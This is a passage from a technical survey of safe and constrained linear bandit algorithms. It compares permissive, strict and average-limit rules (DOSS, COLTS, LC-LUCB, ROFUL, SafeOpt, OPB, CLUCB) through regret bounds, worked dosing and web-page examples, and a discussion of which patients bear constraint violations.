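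Their example has a single dose x between 0 and 1, with a reward of x, a cost of ax and a limit of 0.25 on the cost. The unknown number a is either (1 − k)/2 or (1 + k)/2. With k = 0.1, these are 0.45 and 0.55, and the best doses are 0.556 and 0.455. If the learner gives a dose of 0.5, its reward is 0.056 below the best possible when a is 0.45, and its cost is 0.025 over the limit when a is 0.55. A lower dose increases the possible loss of reward and a higher one increases the possible excess, so no dose is good in both cases.

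The learner needs about 1/k² rounds to tell the two values apart and loses an amount proportional to k in each round, so the total loss is proportional to 1/k. Setting k = 1/√T makes the total loss proportional to √T. The doses at the ends of the range, 0 and 1, are clearly wrong in both cases, so the loss does not come from the difficulty of rejecting bad alternatives.

The same paper's algorithm, DOSLB (later called DOSS), keeps every action that is feasible under at least one plausible set of cost weights, then chooses the one with the highest optimistic reward. Its regret and summed excess are both of order d√T, up to logarithmic factors. Under a mild condition on the problem, its regret falls to order d² ln²T divided by a gap that measures how clearly the wrong solutions differ from the right one. The part of each excess above any fixed tolerance also adds up to at most a multiple of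 ln²T.

DOSS therefore loses little reward but can violate the limits often. Once it has identified which limits restrict the best feasible action, it chooses actions with at least as much reward as that one. The best feasible action is unique in this setting, so any other action with at least that much reward must be infeasible. The number of violations N can thus be close to the number of rounds, although most violations become very small.

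In a simulation of 10,000 rounds with a limit of 0.5, DOSS had almost no regret and exceeded the limit by a net total of about 800, an average of 0.08 per round. The part of the excess above 0.05 had almost stopped growing after 5,000 rounds. A method that uses actions only after the data show that they meet the limit had no violations but lost more than 7,000 of a possible 20,000 in reward.

### Faster methods based on sampling

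The main practical problem with DOSS is computation. Choosing its action is NP-hard, so no known method always does it in reasonable time on large problems. An approximation solves (2d)^(m+1) smaller problems per round, where d is the number of features and m is the number of limits. With nine of each, that is about 3.6 trillion problems per round.

Gangrade and Saligrama avoid this by adding random noise to the estimated weights and treating the result as the true weights. The learner then only has to find the best action for known linear rewards and limits. If the set of possible actions also has linear boundaries, this is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly.

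They add a random vector to the reward weights and subtract the same vector from the cost weights of every limit. A draw that raises the best action's estimated reward therefore also lowers its estimated cost under every limit. With separate noise for each limit, the best action would need a favorable draw for every one, and the chance of that falls quickly as the number of limits grows.

Even with shared noise, a single draw can make the best action look infeasible, the same problem that random cost draws had earlier. Two versions of the method solve this. R-COLTS makes multiple draws per round and uses the one with the highest predicted reward. With the settings in the proof and δ = 0.1, it needs about 97 draws in round 50,000. E-COLTS makes one draw but adds forced exploration, cycling through a fixed set of well-spread actions, so that the noise eventually becomes too small to rule out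 an action well inside the limits.

| Method | Assumption | Regret | Summed excess | Computation per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOSS | a feasible action exists | d√T | d√T | NP-hard |
| E-COLTS | an action strictly within every limit exists | (1 + Δ/s) d^1.5 √T + d³/s⁴ | d^1.5 √T | one linear program |
| R-COLTS | a feasible action exists | d^1.5 √T | d^1.5 √T | a number of linear programs that grows with ln t |

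The table leaves out logarithmic factors and constants. In the row for E-COLTS, s is how far some action lies within the limits, and Δ is how much less reward it gives than the best one. The learner doesn't need to know which action this is, and the bound holds for whichever action makes it smallest. All three methods match the lower bound's √T dependence on the length of the run. The sampling methods' bounds are worse than DOSS's by a factor of √d, as are those of all known efficient methods for linear bandits.

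E-COLTS has the weakest theoretical guarantee of the three. With nine features and s = 0.1, d³/s⁴ is 7.3 million, so its regret bound is informative only in very long runs. With nine features and nine limits, its schedule could also require more than 20,000 forced exploration rounds in the first 50,000, with actions chosen without regard to cost. Gangrade and Saligrama believe that most of this exploration is unnecessary in practice, but they cannot prove it. R-COLTS needs no such schedule, and its guarantee extends almost unchanged to problems with contexts. Extending E-COLTS to these problems requires a way to explore every feature direction whatever contexts arrive.

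The simulation, with nine features and nine limits, used one draw per round and no forced exploration, which was possible because taking no action was always feasible. After 50,000 rounds, the median regret was about 600 and the summed excess was roughly 3,300, an average of 0.07 per round, or about a quarter of the limit of 0.27. Redrawing once per round reduced the regret considerably and increased the excess slightly. The noise was also about a tenth of what the proofs require, so the experiment supports the general approach more than the two algorithms as published.

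### Who bears the violations

In their paper on linear problems, Chen and colleagues give two reasons to tolerate small violations. First, harm usually increases gradually, so a dose slightly above the limit has almost the same effect as one slightly below it. Engineers build in safety margins for the same reason. Second, the limit applies to a mean, so even actions that satisfy it harm some people.

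These are good reasons to accept the many tiny violations late in a run, but not the early ones, which can be of any size. Suppose a sixth dose caused infections in 71% of patients and was also the most effective. The main term of the theorem implies that about 19 patients in 50,000 would receive it. Their expected excess is about 9 infections, compared with 47 for the patients on 300 mg. The sixth dose therefore looks like the smaller problem when measured by total excess, although each of the 19 patients faces a much greater danger than a patient on 300 mg.

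Later patients benefit from what the learner finds out, but these 19 do not. Such patients are rare because their number grows only logarithmically, but that does not make their treatment acceptable. Chen and colleagues argue against average limits because safety has to hold for each individual, and their own argument applies here too.

The objection matters less when the same people bear the risk and share the benefit, as with users who receive a few too many notifications while an app learns their preferences. It also matters less when the actions have nothing in common, because the only alternative is never to try an unfamiliar one. For patients, the permissive rule is defensible only if the worst plausible outcome of a single try is acceptable. Before the run, doctors would have to use laboratory results or earlier records to remove any dose that fails this test, because the rule can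 exclude a dose only after someone has taken it.

A user can also reduce violations by giving the learner a stricter limit than the real one. Any action over the real limit then exceeds the stricter one by at least the difference between them, so the contextual bound on M covers every real violation. For the arthritis doses, using a limit of 0.19 when the real one is 0.21 reduces the expected number of real violations from about 880 to 670, and the best dose, 75 mg, stays available. At 0.18, the learner would eventually rule out that dose too and leave every patient on the placebo.

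## Using actions only once the data clear them

Unlike the permissive rule, the strict rule never lets the learner use an undecided action, so the learner has to start from an action it already knows is safe. In each round, it

1. computes an upper confidence bound on the mean cost of each action;
2. keeps the safe action and every action whose upper bound is at most τ;
3. chooses the kept action with the highest upper bound on reward and adds the result to its data.

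With probability at least 1 − δ, the linear model's intervals hold for all actions in all rounds. When they do, the true mean cost of each chosen action is no higher than its upper bound, which is at most τ. The run therefore has no violations, whatever contexts arrive, so the count N and the summed excess S are both zero.

The probability δ limits the chance that the intervals fail at any point in the run, but it does not limit the harm if they do. At δ = 0.01, a trial of 400 patients has at least a 99% chance of no violations. In the other 1% of trials, any number of patients could receive an infeasible dose, so the guarantee alone allows an average of up to four violations per trial. Lowering δ to 0.0001 reduces this bound to 0.04 and, with five features, widens the intervals by only about 16%.

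### Why the learner needs intermediate actions

If actions are unrelated, the learner can never clear a new one, because it would have to try the action to get data on it. Even a linear model that relates the actions may not be enough. Suppose the limit is 0.3 and a new drug comes only in a full dose, which has an upper bound of 0.9. The learner can't give that dose, and if no permitted action involves the drug, it gets no new data on the drug's effect, so the upper bound never falls.

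The learner therefore needs access to every action on the line between the safe action and any other available action, as Pacchiano and colleagues require. They call such a set of actions *star-convex*. Any convex set that contains the safe action is star-convex, and so is a set of lines that meet only at the safe action. Gangrade and Saligrama give the example of several treatments, each available at any dose, with no treatment as the common starting point.

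Without this condition, the strict rule still keeps the learner within the limit, but the regret guarantee no longer holds. A learner that may randomize between separate actions does not need intermediate ones, but only if the limit applies to the policy's average cost.

### Safe-LUCB: a warm-up without violations

Amani and colleagues designed Safe-LUCB for problems such as managing electricity demand without exceeding the grid's operating limits. In their model, the learner observes only the loss it wants to minimize, never the cost. The mean cost of an action x is ⟨Bx, μ⟩, where B is a known matrix and μ contains the same unknown weights that determine the loss.

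The learner knows that the weights have a length of at most S, so the cost of x cannot exceed S‖Bx‖ (here with the ordinary length of a vector). Every action with

‖Bx‖ ≤ τ/S

is therefore feasible for every set of weights of the allowed size. Safe-LUCB begins with a warm-up that picks actions at random from this set. If B is the identity matrix, S = 1 and τ = 0.5, the warm-up can use any action of length up to 0.5. It is forced exploration, but it costs reward rather than violations. Afterwards the learner follows the strict rule, and the set of cleared actions grows as the intervals narrow.

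How well this works depends on the *room*, the amount by which the cost of the best feasible action falls below the limit. Amani and colleagues call this the safety gap, a third meaning of that term. If the room is positive, a long enough warm-up clears the best action, and the learner is then free to choose it. The warm-up must have a length proportional to (ln T)/room², and the regret is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors.

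If the best action is exactly at the limit, no amount of data clears it completely. After n warm-up rounds, the confidence intervals have width of order 1/√n, and the learner may lose about that much reward in every later round. Over T rounds, the total loss is of order n + T/√n, which is smallest when n is proportional to T^(2/3). The regret is then of order T^(2/3) rather than √T, which for a million rounds is 10,000 rather than 1,000, ignoring constants. The same bound applies if the best action is below the limit but the learner doesn't know by how much.

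Knowing the room is less useful than these rates suggest unless the run is very long. Here are the warm-ups that the theorems prescribe for two features, a limit of 0.5, a room of 0.1, noise of ½ and δ = 0.01, with B as the identity matrix, weights and actions no longer than 1, and random actions of length 0.5:

| Rounds in the run | Warm-up if the learner knows the room | Warm-up if it doesn't |
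|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 104,000 | 64,000 |
| 100 million | 124,000 | 1.5 million |

In the shorter run, the learner would do better to ignore its knowledge of the gap between the best action and the safety limit. A variant called GSLUCB estimates this gap during the warm-up and ends the warm-up at whichever of the two lengths comes first. In a simulation where the gap was above zero, GSLUCB did better than Safe-LUCB run without knowledge of the gap, but it has no separate regret analysis.

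### LC-LUCB: moving outward from a known safe action

LC-LUCB (Linear Constraint Linear UCB), by Pacchiano and colleagues, needs no warm-up. The learner observes a cost in every round and knows a safe action x₀ and that action's mean cost c₀ and mean reward r₀. The other actions may change each round with the context.

Knowing c₀ leaves the learner less to estimate. It can split any action x into a part along x₀, whose cost it knows exactly, and a remainder z. The cautious cost of the action is

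U(x) = (known cost of the part along x₀) + ⟨z, μ̂⟩ + β‖z‖,

where μ̂ and the norm ‖z‖ come from the remainders of past actions. The data clear x if U(x) is at most τ.

An action with a higher cautious cost can still serve as a target. The learner blends it with the safe action, and the earlier formula for a first step gives the largest fraction γ of the way it can go, with U in place of the worst possible cost of 1:

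γ = (τ − c₀) / (U − c₀).

For a safe action with a cost of 0.1 and a limit of 0.3:

| Cautious cost of the target | Fraction of the way | Rounds until the next row | Full-strength tries with the same information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2/0.8 = 25% | 570 | 82 |
| 0.5 | 0.2/0.4 = 50% | 1,290 | 800 |
| 0.3 | 0.2/0.2 = 100% | – | – |

The last two columns assume that the target's true cost is 0.2, the estimate is accurate, β is 3 and the target's remainder z has length 1. A blend that goes 25% of the way to the target has a remainder a quarter as long. The matrix V grows with the square of that length, so each round provides a sixteenth as much information as trying the target at full strength. The first steps therefore take by far the most rounds for what the learner gains. The cautious approach takes about 1,860 rounds in total, compared with 880 for a learner that could use the target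 at full strength from the start.

If the target's true cost is exactly 0.3, its cautious cost stays slightly above the limit as long as the intervals contain the true cost. The fraction then approaches 100% without reaching it.

Dragazis and Pacchiano, who limit the realized cost, need no separate safe action because a dose of zero has no cost in their model.

### Why LC-LUCB enlarges the bonus for reward

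With an ordinary UCB bonus, the strict rule can leave the best action unexplored. Suppose the target in the table has a mean reward of 0.9 and the safe action has a mean reward of 0.5. A blend with 25% weight on the target earns 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.60 on average. If the reward interval for the target has a half-width of 0.7, the blend's half-width is about 0.18, so its upper bound is about 0.78. If another cleared action is known to earn 0.85, the learner will choose that action and collect no more data on the target, although the target is feasible and better.

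In an unconstrained problem this is much less likely, because the learner can compare the target itself, using its upper bound of 1.60. UCB's regret analysis relies on the fact that the chosen action's upper bound is at least as high as the best action's true reward. Under the strict rule, this argument fails whenever the best action has not yet been cleared.

Pacchiano and colleagues restore it by multiplying the reward bonus by

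α = 1 + 2(1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀).

The factor's size comes from comparing what a blend loses with what its bonus adds. Let w be the half-width of the cost interval for the best feasible action.

- The best action's true cost is at most τ. Its estimate may be too high by w, and the cautious cost adds another w, so U is at most τ + 2w.
- The learner can therefore go at least a fraction γ = (τ − c₀)/(τ − c₀ + 2w) of the way.
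- The blend earns less than the best action by (1 − γ) times the difference in reward between the best action and the safe one. That difference is at most 1 − r₀, because rewards are at most 1.
- After covering the possible error in the reward estimate, the blend has at least (α − 1)γw of its bonus left.

The remaining bonus makes up for the lost reward if (α − 1)γw is at least (1 − γ)(1 − r₀). Since (1 − γ)/γ is at most 2w/(τ − c₀), setting α − 1 = 2(1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀) is enough. The width w cancels, so the same α works in every round.

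In the example, α = 1 + 2 × 0.5/0.2 = 6, which raises the blend's upper bound from 0.78 to 1.65. The learner then moves toward the target instead of settling at 0.85.

When there are several safety limits, the learner uses only actions that the data clear under every one, and the smallest slack among the limits replaces τ − c₀ in the formula.

### The price in reward

With probability at least 1 − δ, LC-LUCB's regret is at most

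αβ√(2dT ln(1 + TL²/λ)).

Ignoring logarithmic factors, this is of order (1 + (1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀)) d√T. An unconstrained learner has regret of order d√T, so the ratio (1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀) measures how much harder the strict rule makes the problem. (One sentence in the paper states that a larger ratio makes the problem easier, but its theorems clearly show the opposite.) The problem is easy if the safe action's reward is near the maximum or its cost is far below the limit, and hardest if its reward is low and its cost is close to the limit.

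With five features, δ = 0.01 and α = 6, the bound is about 409,000 for a million rounds. A learner that always repeated the safe action, with its reward of 0.5, would lose at most 500,000. For ten million rounds, the bound is 1.5 million and that learner would lose at most 5 million, so the guarantee becomes useful only in long runs. If the slack were 0.02 instead of 0.2, α would be 51, and the bound for ten million rounds would exceed the loss from never exploring.

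Some of this price is unavoidable. Pacchiano and colleagues prove that, for every algorithm, there is a problem on which the regret is at least

B = max( d√T/(8e²), (1 − r₀)/(21(τ − c₀)²) ),

provided that the number of rounds T is at least d − 1 and at least 168eB/(1 − r₀). The first term is the usual price of learning in a linear bandit. The second is due to the limit. When it is the larger of the two, the condition on T works out at about 21.7/(τ − c₀)² rounds. For r₀ = 0.5:

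| Slack τ − c₀ | Second term | Shortest run to which it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 2,200 |
| 0.01 | 238 | 217,000 |
| 0.001 | 23,800 | 21.7 million |

The proof compares two problems that differ only in the cost of one action, which is above the limit by twice the slack in one problem and below it by the slack in the other. A smaller slack brings these two costs closer together, and the number of tries needed to tell them apart grows with 1/slack². When the action is over the limit, a learner can use it only by mixing it with a lower-cost action, which loses reward.

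Each tenfold reduction in slack multiplies the second term by 100, but even in the shortest run the theorem covers, that term amounts to only about 0.001 of reward per round. The theorem matters more when the slack shrinks as the run gets longer. If the slack is proportional to 1/√T, with a large enough constant to meet the condition on T, the minimum regret is proportional to T, so the average loss per round does not fall to zero as T grows.

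The upper and lower bounds leave a wide gap, and Pacchiano and colleagues say it is still open whether the square of the slack belongs in the lower bound. *Safe Quantum Stochastic Linear Bandits* (2026) gives another lower bound for ordinary, non-quantum actions. It needs only two features and one limit, and it applies to any learner that meets the limit in every round with probability at least 3/4. On some problem, such a learner has at least an even chance of regret of order

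(reward gap of the safe action) × min(T, 1/slack),

even if it knows the slack exactly. This grows more slowly as the slack shrinks, but it has no minimum run length. At a slack of 0.001, the regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds for roughly the first thousand.

### When the learner doesn't know the safe action's cost

If the learner knows that an action is safe but not by how much, it can first repeat that action to estimate the slack, as mentioned earlier. The version in Pacchiano and colleagues stops at the first round t in which

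ĉ₀ + 3√(2 ln(2T/δ)/t) ≤ τ,

where ĉ₀ is the average cost so far. If the intervals hold, this happens after between 8 and 32 times ln(2T/δ)/(τ − c₀)² rounds, and the estimated slack is then between half and one and a half times the true value. In a run of a million rounds with δ = 0.01:

| True slack | Rounds spent on the safe action |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3,800 to 15,300 |
| 0.1 | 15,300 to 61,200 |
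| 0.01 | more than the whole run |

If the learner doesn't know the safe action's reward, it estimates 1 − r₀ in the same way. It continues until both estimates are good enough, then uses them to set the reward bonus and runs LC-LUCB, now also estimating the cost along the safe action.

These rounds can take up a large part of a short run, so it makes sense to measure the slack from old records where they exist.

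### Safe Thompson sampling and S-COLTS

Random draws can replace the upper bounds on reward here, as under the permissive rule. Moradipari, Amani and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information*, add random noise to the estimated reward weights and choose the cleared action that is best under the noisy weights. Their algorithm, Safe-LTS, adds no noise to the cost bounds, so the guarantee against violations is the same as before.

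Safe-LTS has the same problem with its random draws that LC-LUCB has with its bonus. In the early rounds the cleared actions are all small, so even a draw that points in the right direction may not make any of them look as good as the best action. Safe-LTS compensates by multiplying the noise by 1 + 2LS/τ. With actions and weights no longer than 1, this factor is 5 at a limit of 0.5 and 21 at a limit of 0.1. The regret of Safe-LTS is of order d^1.5 √T, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is the same dependence on d and T as Thompson sampling has without a limit.

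Pacchiano and colleagues compared Safe-LTS with LC-LUCB in simulations with ten features and limits of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. LC-LUCB had the lower regret at all three limits. Each result is an average over only ten runs, and the safe action was always zero and had no cost.

Gangrade and Saligrama also add noise to the cost weights. Their algorithm S-COLTS is the strict counterpart of E-COLTS and R-COLTS and uses the same shared noise. The learner finds the best action under the noisy weights, which may well be infeasible, and then moves it back toward the safe action until its upper confidence bound on cost is at most τ. If M is the largest amount by which the noisy cost can be wrong for this action, the learner keeps at least a fraction

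slack/(slack + M)

of the way to it. This fraction approaches 1 as the data accumulate and M shrinks.

S-COLTS is faster than Safe-LTS. Safe-LTS has to optimize over a set with curved boundaries, because the width of the cost interval is part of the constraint. S-COLTS first solves a problem with straight boundaries and then only has to search along one line. Gangrade and Saligrama report that curved constraints often make the optimization ten times slower.

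Because of the final move back toward the safe action, the guarantee against violations also doesn't depend on the amount of noise. Only the confidence bound determines how far the learner moves from the safe action. Users can therefore add much less noise than the proof of the regret bound needs, which usually works better in practice.

If the learner doesn't know how far the safe action falls below the safety limit (its slack), S-COLTS first repeats that action until the lower bound on the slack is at least half the upper bound. It also returns to the safe action later whenever its estimate for that action is too uncertain compared with the slack.

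### Choosing a direction before a distance

LC-LUCB must set its enlarged bonus before the run, using worst-case values, so it may explore more than an easy problem requires. *Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits* (Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh, 2023) avoids this by using both the permissive and the strict rule in each round. Its algorithm, ROFUL, targets the action with the highest optimistic reward among those the data have not ruled out. It then moves from the zero action toward that target only as far as the strict rule allows.

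As long as the confidence intervals contain the true values, the learner never rules out the best feasible action. The target's upper bound on reward is therefore at least that action's true reward, so ROFUL needs no extra bonus. The learner uses the permissive rule to choose what to learn about. This causes no violations because the learner doesn't take the target at full strength until the data show that it is safe.

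In ROFUL's setting, the zero action is safe and has no cost, so the slack equals the limit τ. Its regret bound is

2 (‖θ‖ + Sₐ)/τ · β√(2dT ln(1 + T/(λd))),

where ‖θ‖ is the true length of the reward weights and Sₐ is the known maximum length of the cost weights. A method with a fixed enlarged bonus has the same bound with S_θ + τ in place of ‖θ‖ + Sₐ, where S_θ is the known maximum length of the reward weights. If both maximum lengths are 1 and the limit is 0.5, ROFUL has the better bound when the true reward weights are shorter than 0.5.

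Simulations partly support this comparison. With ten random directions and limits between 0.25 and 1, ROFUL had lower average regret over 30 trials than a method with a fixed bonus. With limits between 0.05 and 0.25, the averages were similar, but ROFUL's results varied more from trial to trial.

The problem is easier when the best action in the right direction earns at least Δ more than any feasible action in another direction. Once the learner has found that direction, it only has to learn the distance, however many features there are. A version of ROFUL that is given Δ has regret of order d²/Δ + √T instead of d√T, leaving out logarithmic factors and the dependence on the limit. A related algorithm, Safe-PE, drops poor directions in phases and has regret of order √(dT) when there are few directions. In a test with ten directions, though, ROFUL did better despite its weaker bound.

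The main drawback, as Gangrade and Saligrama point out, is that choosing a target this way is as impractical on large problems as DOSS is.

| Method | Order of regret | Main work in each round |
|---|---|---|
| Safe-LUCB | √T if the learner knows the room, otherwise T^(2/3) | hard in general |
| LC-LUCB | (1 + (1 − r₀)/s) d√T | one search per line if the actions form a few lines, otherwise hard |
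| Safe-LTS | d^1.5 √T/τ | one problem with curved constraints |
| S-COLTS | (1 + Δ₀/s) d^1.5 √T + Δ₀d²/s² | one linear program if the action set has straight boundaries |
| ROFUL | d√T/τ | hard in general |

Here s is the slack and Δ₀ is how much less the safe action earns than the best feasible one. The table omits logarithmic factors and constants. For Safe-LUCB, it also omits the dependence on d.

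LC-LUCB is a reasonable choice for a few treatments with adjustable doses, because the best blend on each line is always at one end of its cleared part, so the learner only has to find how far each line is cleared and compare the ends. If a dose combines many drugs, S-COLTS is probably more practical, although its regret bound is larger by a factor of √d.

### Costs that are smooth but not linear

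Many costs don't follow a straight line. Gaussian-process methods assume that similar settings have similar costs, so a trial of one dose also provides information about nearby doses. The best known is SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015. A Gaussian process uses the data so far to compute an estimated cost and a standard deviation for every setting. The standard deviation is small near settings the learner has already tried.

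SafeOpt starts from a set of settings that the user knows are safe. In each round, it finds the cleared settings and picks out the *maximizers*, which might have the highest reward, and the *expanders*, whose results might clear new settings. It then tries the most uncertain setting in either group (*Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, 2025). It therefore uses some trials only to enlarge the cleared set, even at settings with a poor reward.

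LoSBO relies on smoothness instead of the blends that LC-LUCB uses, and it needs only an upper limit on how quickly the function can change. Suppose the cost can rise by at most 0.5 per unit of dose. If the cost of a 1-unit dose has an upper bound of 0.15 and the safety limit is 0.35, every dose up to 1 + 0.20/0.5 = 1.4 units is safe.

The guarantee depends on the assumption about smoothness, and *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) warns that it is not always clear how to choose the settings of the Gaussian process for an unknown function. SafeOpt can also find only the best setting reachable from its starting set in safe steps. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) notes that a learner that explores cautiously from a poor starting set may never leave it.

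Some newer methods keep SafeOpt's strict guarantee. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) changes how the learner computes its intervals but still proves that, with high probability, every trial is safe. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, da Silva and Jensen, 2026) gives a weaker guarantee because its safety limit is harder to check. In its example, a new blood-pressure drug must not do much worse than the standard treatment would have done for the same patient. Nobody observes the patient's outcome under the standard treatment, so the learner estimates an upper bound on it from earlier patients, using the size of past prediction errors as the margin.

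Their algorithm then widens its intervals when violations have been too frequent and narrows them when violations have been rare. This keeps the share of violations at or below a rate the user chooses. At a rate of 1%, a trial of 400 patients may have four violations, and the algorithm can become less cautious while it stays within that limit. Under the strict rule with δ = 0.01, at least 99 in 100 such trials would have no violations.

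## Keeping a limit on average

Under the strict rule, a learner can never move beyond the safe action if trying one action gives it no information about the others. A limit on an average lets it explore, because the safe action's slack can offset trials of unknown actions that might exceed the limit. The learner can use the slack immediately by choosing at random, save it for later rounds, or exceed the limit first and make up for it afterwards.

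### Mixing an unknown action with the safe one

Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints*, introduced two algorithms that choose at random in every round. The simpler one, OPB, treats each action separately. It computes an upper confidence bound on each action's reward, uʳ, and another on its cost, uᶜ. It then finds the probabilities π that

maximize Σₐ πₐ uʳₐ, subject to Σₐ πₐ uᶜₐ ≤ τ,

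and draws an action with those probabilities. This is a linear program. With a single limit, it always has a solution that uses at most two actions, so the learner can compute the solution directly.

Suppose that the safe action has a cost of 0.1, the limit is 0.3, and the learner knows only that a new action costs at most 1. If it picks the new action with probability p, the average cost is at most 0.1(1 − p) + p. This meets the limit as long as

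p ≤ (0.3 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.1) = 0.22.

The formula is the same as for the first step toward an untried dose, with a probability in place of part of a dose. The method therefore also works for a choice between surgery and a pill, although each patient still gets one or the other. (The published pseudocode starts with intervals of zero width, so the user has to set an untried action's upper cost to 1.)

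If the new action's cost is in fact 1, the policy's average cost is 0.78 × 0.1 + 0.22 × 1 = 0.30, which meets the limit in every round. However, the learner still takes the new action, which is infeasible, in about 222 of every 1,000 rounds. Because the limit applies to the probabilities rather than to the actions drawn, the average cost of the chosen actions is slightly above 0.30 in roughly half of such runs.

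More data can make infeasible choices more common. As the upper bound on the new action's cost falls toward the true value, the permitted probability rises. If the new action earns more than the safe one, the learner eventually uses it this often:

| True cost of the new action | Share of rounds | Excess per use | Summed excess in 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100% | none | 0 |
| 0.4 | 67% | 0.1 | 67 |
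| 0.5 | 50% | 0.2 | 100 |
| 1.0 | 22% | 0.7 | 156 |

For a cost of 0.5, the share rises slowly. With OPB's intervals, δ = 0.01 and a run of 10,000 rounds, it is only 35% after 3,500 rounds, by which time the learner has used the new action about 1,000 times.

These shares are correct under a limit on the policy's average, as they were in the two-action problem, but uses that bring no benefit are harder to defend. The cautious cost bounds may exclude the best mixture at first, so OPB enlarges its bonus for uncertain rewards, as LC-LUCB does. The 2020 version multiplies the bonus by 1 + 2/(τ − c₀), which is 11 in the example. Pacchiano and colleagues later reduced this to LC-LUCB's factor, which is 6 if the safe action earns 0.5.

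Even a factor of 6 makes the learner slow to drop a bad action. Suppose the new action has a cost of 1 and a reward of only 0.4, so it is worse than the safe action in both respects. Its upper bound on reward stays above 0.5 until the learner has tried it about 114,000 times. In a run of 10,000 rounds, the learner therefore never drops it and chooses it 22% of the time. This may partly explain why, in Chen and colleagues' simulation, a method of this kind chose the infeasible action at least 8,000 times, compared with about 550 for the permissive rule.

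OPB's regret is of order (1 + (1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀))√(KT), apart from logarithmic factors. With five actions, δ = 0.01 and a value of 6 for the factor in parentheses, the full bound is about 431,000 for a million rounds, while a learner that never explored would have a regret of at most 500,000. Pacchiano and colleagues prove that the slack term in their lower bound for the strict limit also applies here, so averaging doesn't remove the penalty for a small slack.

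The second algorithm, OPLB, uses the linear model, so trying one action also provides information about others. It describes each policy by the average feature vector of its actions and computes the cautious cost of that average. The learner observes the result of only the action it draws, which adds a term to the regret bound. OPLB accepts any set of actions, but finding its policy can be impractical even when the actions lie on a few lines extending from the safe action, the case LC-LUCB handles easily.

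### Costs that are not linear

Pacchiano and colleagues also extend the method to nonlinear rewards and costs. Their regret bound depends on the *eluder dimension*, which is roughly the length of the longest series of trials in which a model that fits all the earlier results could still predict each new result wrongly. This number can be very large for flexible models.

Hu, Simchi-Levi and Azizan (2026), in *Eluder-Dimension-Free Regret for Stage-Wise Constrained Contextual Bandits via Offline Regression*, avoid an explicit dependence on it. Their algorithm, CS-UCCB, relies on *offline regression*, which means that it refits its models to the whole record of past rounds. In each round, it

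1. fits one model to the rewards and another to the costs;
2. keeps every candidate cost function that is close enough to the fitted one on the past data, measured by the sum of squared differences;
3. permits a policy in the current context only if its average cost is at most τ under every function it has kept;
4. chooses the permitted policy with the highest predicted reward plus two bonuses, one for actions that its earlier policies would rarely have chosen in this context and one for uncertain costs.

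The learner has no warm-up phase. In the first round it has no data, so it keeps every candidate function. If one of these gives the new action in the example a cost of 1, the first policy can pick that action with probability at most 0.22, as under OPB.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's average cost is within the limit in every round and every context, so low costs for some patients cannot offset high costs for others. Hu and colleagues state that an individual action can still exceed the limit. The regret bound is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, if both regressions are accurate enough and the classes of candidate functions are not too complex. The part of the bound due to costs is divided by the slack.

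The assumptions about cost are fairly strong. The safe action must have the same known cost in every context, and the average of any two candidate cost functions must also be a candidate. Without this second condition or some other structure, even a perfect fit to past data doesn't guarantee that regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The cost assumptions also keep the eluder dimension small, so most of the improvement over the earlier bound concerns rewards.

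Computation may be a bigger obstacle. For each new patient, the learner reruns all of its earlier policies to find out how often they would have chosen an action for that patient. A run of 10,000 rounds therefore takes about 50 million policy calculations.

### Saving credit before exploring

When the limit compares the learner's total reward with a baseline's, the learner can save slack from one round to the next. Kazerouni and colleagues do this with CLUCB (conservative linear UCB). In each round, the algorithm finds the action that ordinary UCB would choose and takes it only if

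(known reward from baseline rounds) + (lower bound on the total reward from exploratory rounds, including this one) ≥ (1 − α) × (the baseline's total so far).

Otherwise it takes the baseline action. The limit therefore holds in every round with probability at least 1 − δ.

In the earlier example, the usual web page earns 0.50 per visitor and α is 0.1, so each visitor to that page adds 0.05 to the reserve. Suppose that a new page earns 0.60 on average and that the observed average is always accurate. With the simple half-width for δ = 0.01, the test works out as follows:

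| Visitors to the new page so far | Lower bound on its average | Visitors to the usual page needed before the next try |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 1 | 0 | 18 |
| 6 | 0 | 63 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 73 |
| 19 | 0.25 | 80 |

The tenth visitor is the first to see the new page. That visitor may well click, but one click doesn't raise the lower bound above zero, so the learner counts the whole reserve of 0.45 as used and builds it up again over the next nine visitors. From the seventh result on, the lower bound is positive and each try uses less of the reserve. No later try needs a larger reserve than 80 visitors provide, so everyone from the 100th visitor on sees the new page.

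If the new page earned only 0.30, the learner would abandon it after 58 tries, when its upper bound fell below 0.50. It would need about 410 visitors to the usual page to cover those tries.

Why does the number of baseline rounds stop growing? After m exploratory rounds, the lower bound on their total reward is too low by an amount that grows like c√m, where c depends on the width of the intervals. Meanwhile, each exploratory round earns more than the required minimum by g = Δ + αr, where r is the baseline's reward and Δ is how much more the new action earns. The reserve therefore has to cover c√m − gm, which is never more than c²/(4g). Each baseline round adds αr, so the learner needs at most about

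c² / (4αr(Δ + αr))

baseline rounds, however long the run is. In the example this gives 77, close to the 80 in the table. At α = 0.01, it gives about 1,100.

The theorem for the linear model has the same form, with c² proportional to d² apart from logarithmic factors. The printed theorem omits the factor αr from the denominator, but the last line of its proof includes it. The constants are so large that, for two features, the earlier values for noise and length, and the same rewards, the theorem allows about 12 million baseline rounds. The regret bound is the usual one for UCB plus a constant for these rounds, whereas in Wu and colleagues' earlier bound the regret added by caution grew with the length of the run.

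In simulations with 100 actions and the tenth-best action as the baseline, CLUCB never broke the limit. Ordinary UCB broke it in a significant share of the first 1,000 rounds, especially when α was small. CLUCB's average regret was flat at first, while it built up its reserve, and later approached UCB's.

Kazerouni and colleagues also give a version for a baseline with unknown rewards. It compares a lower bound on what the learner has earned with an upper bound on what the baseline would have earned, and its regret grows at the same rate.

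### Less cautious bookkeeping

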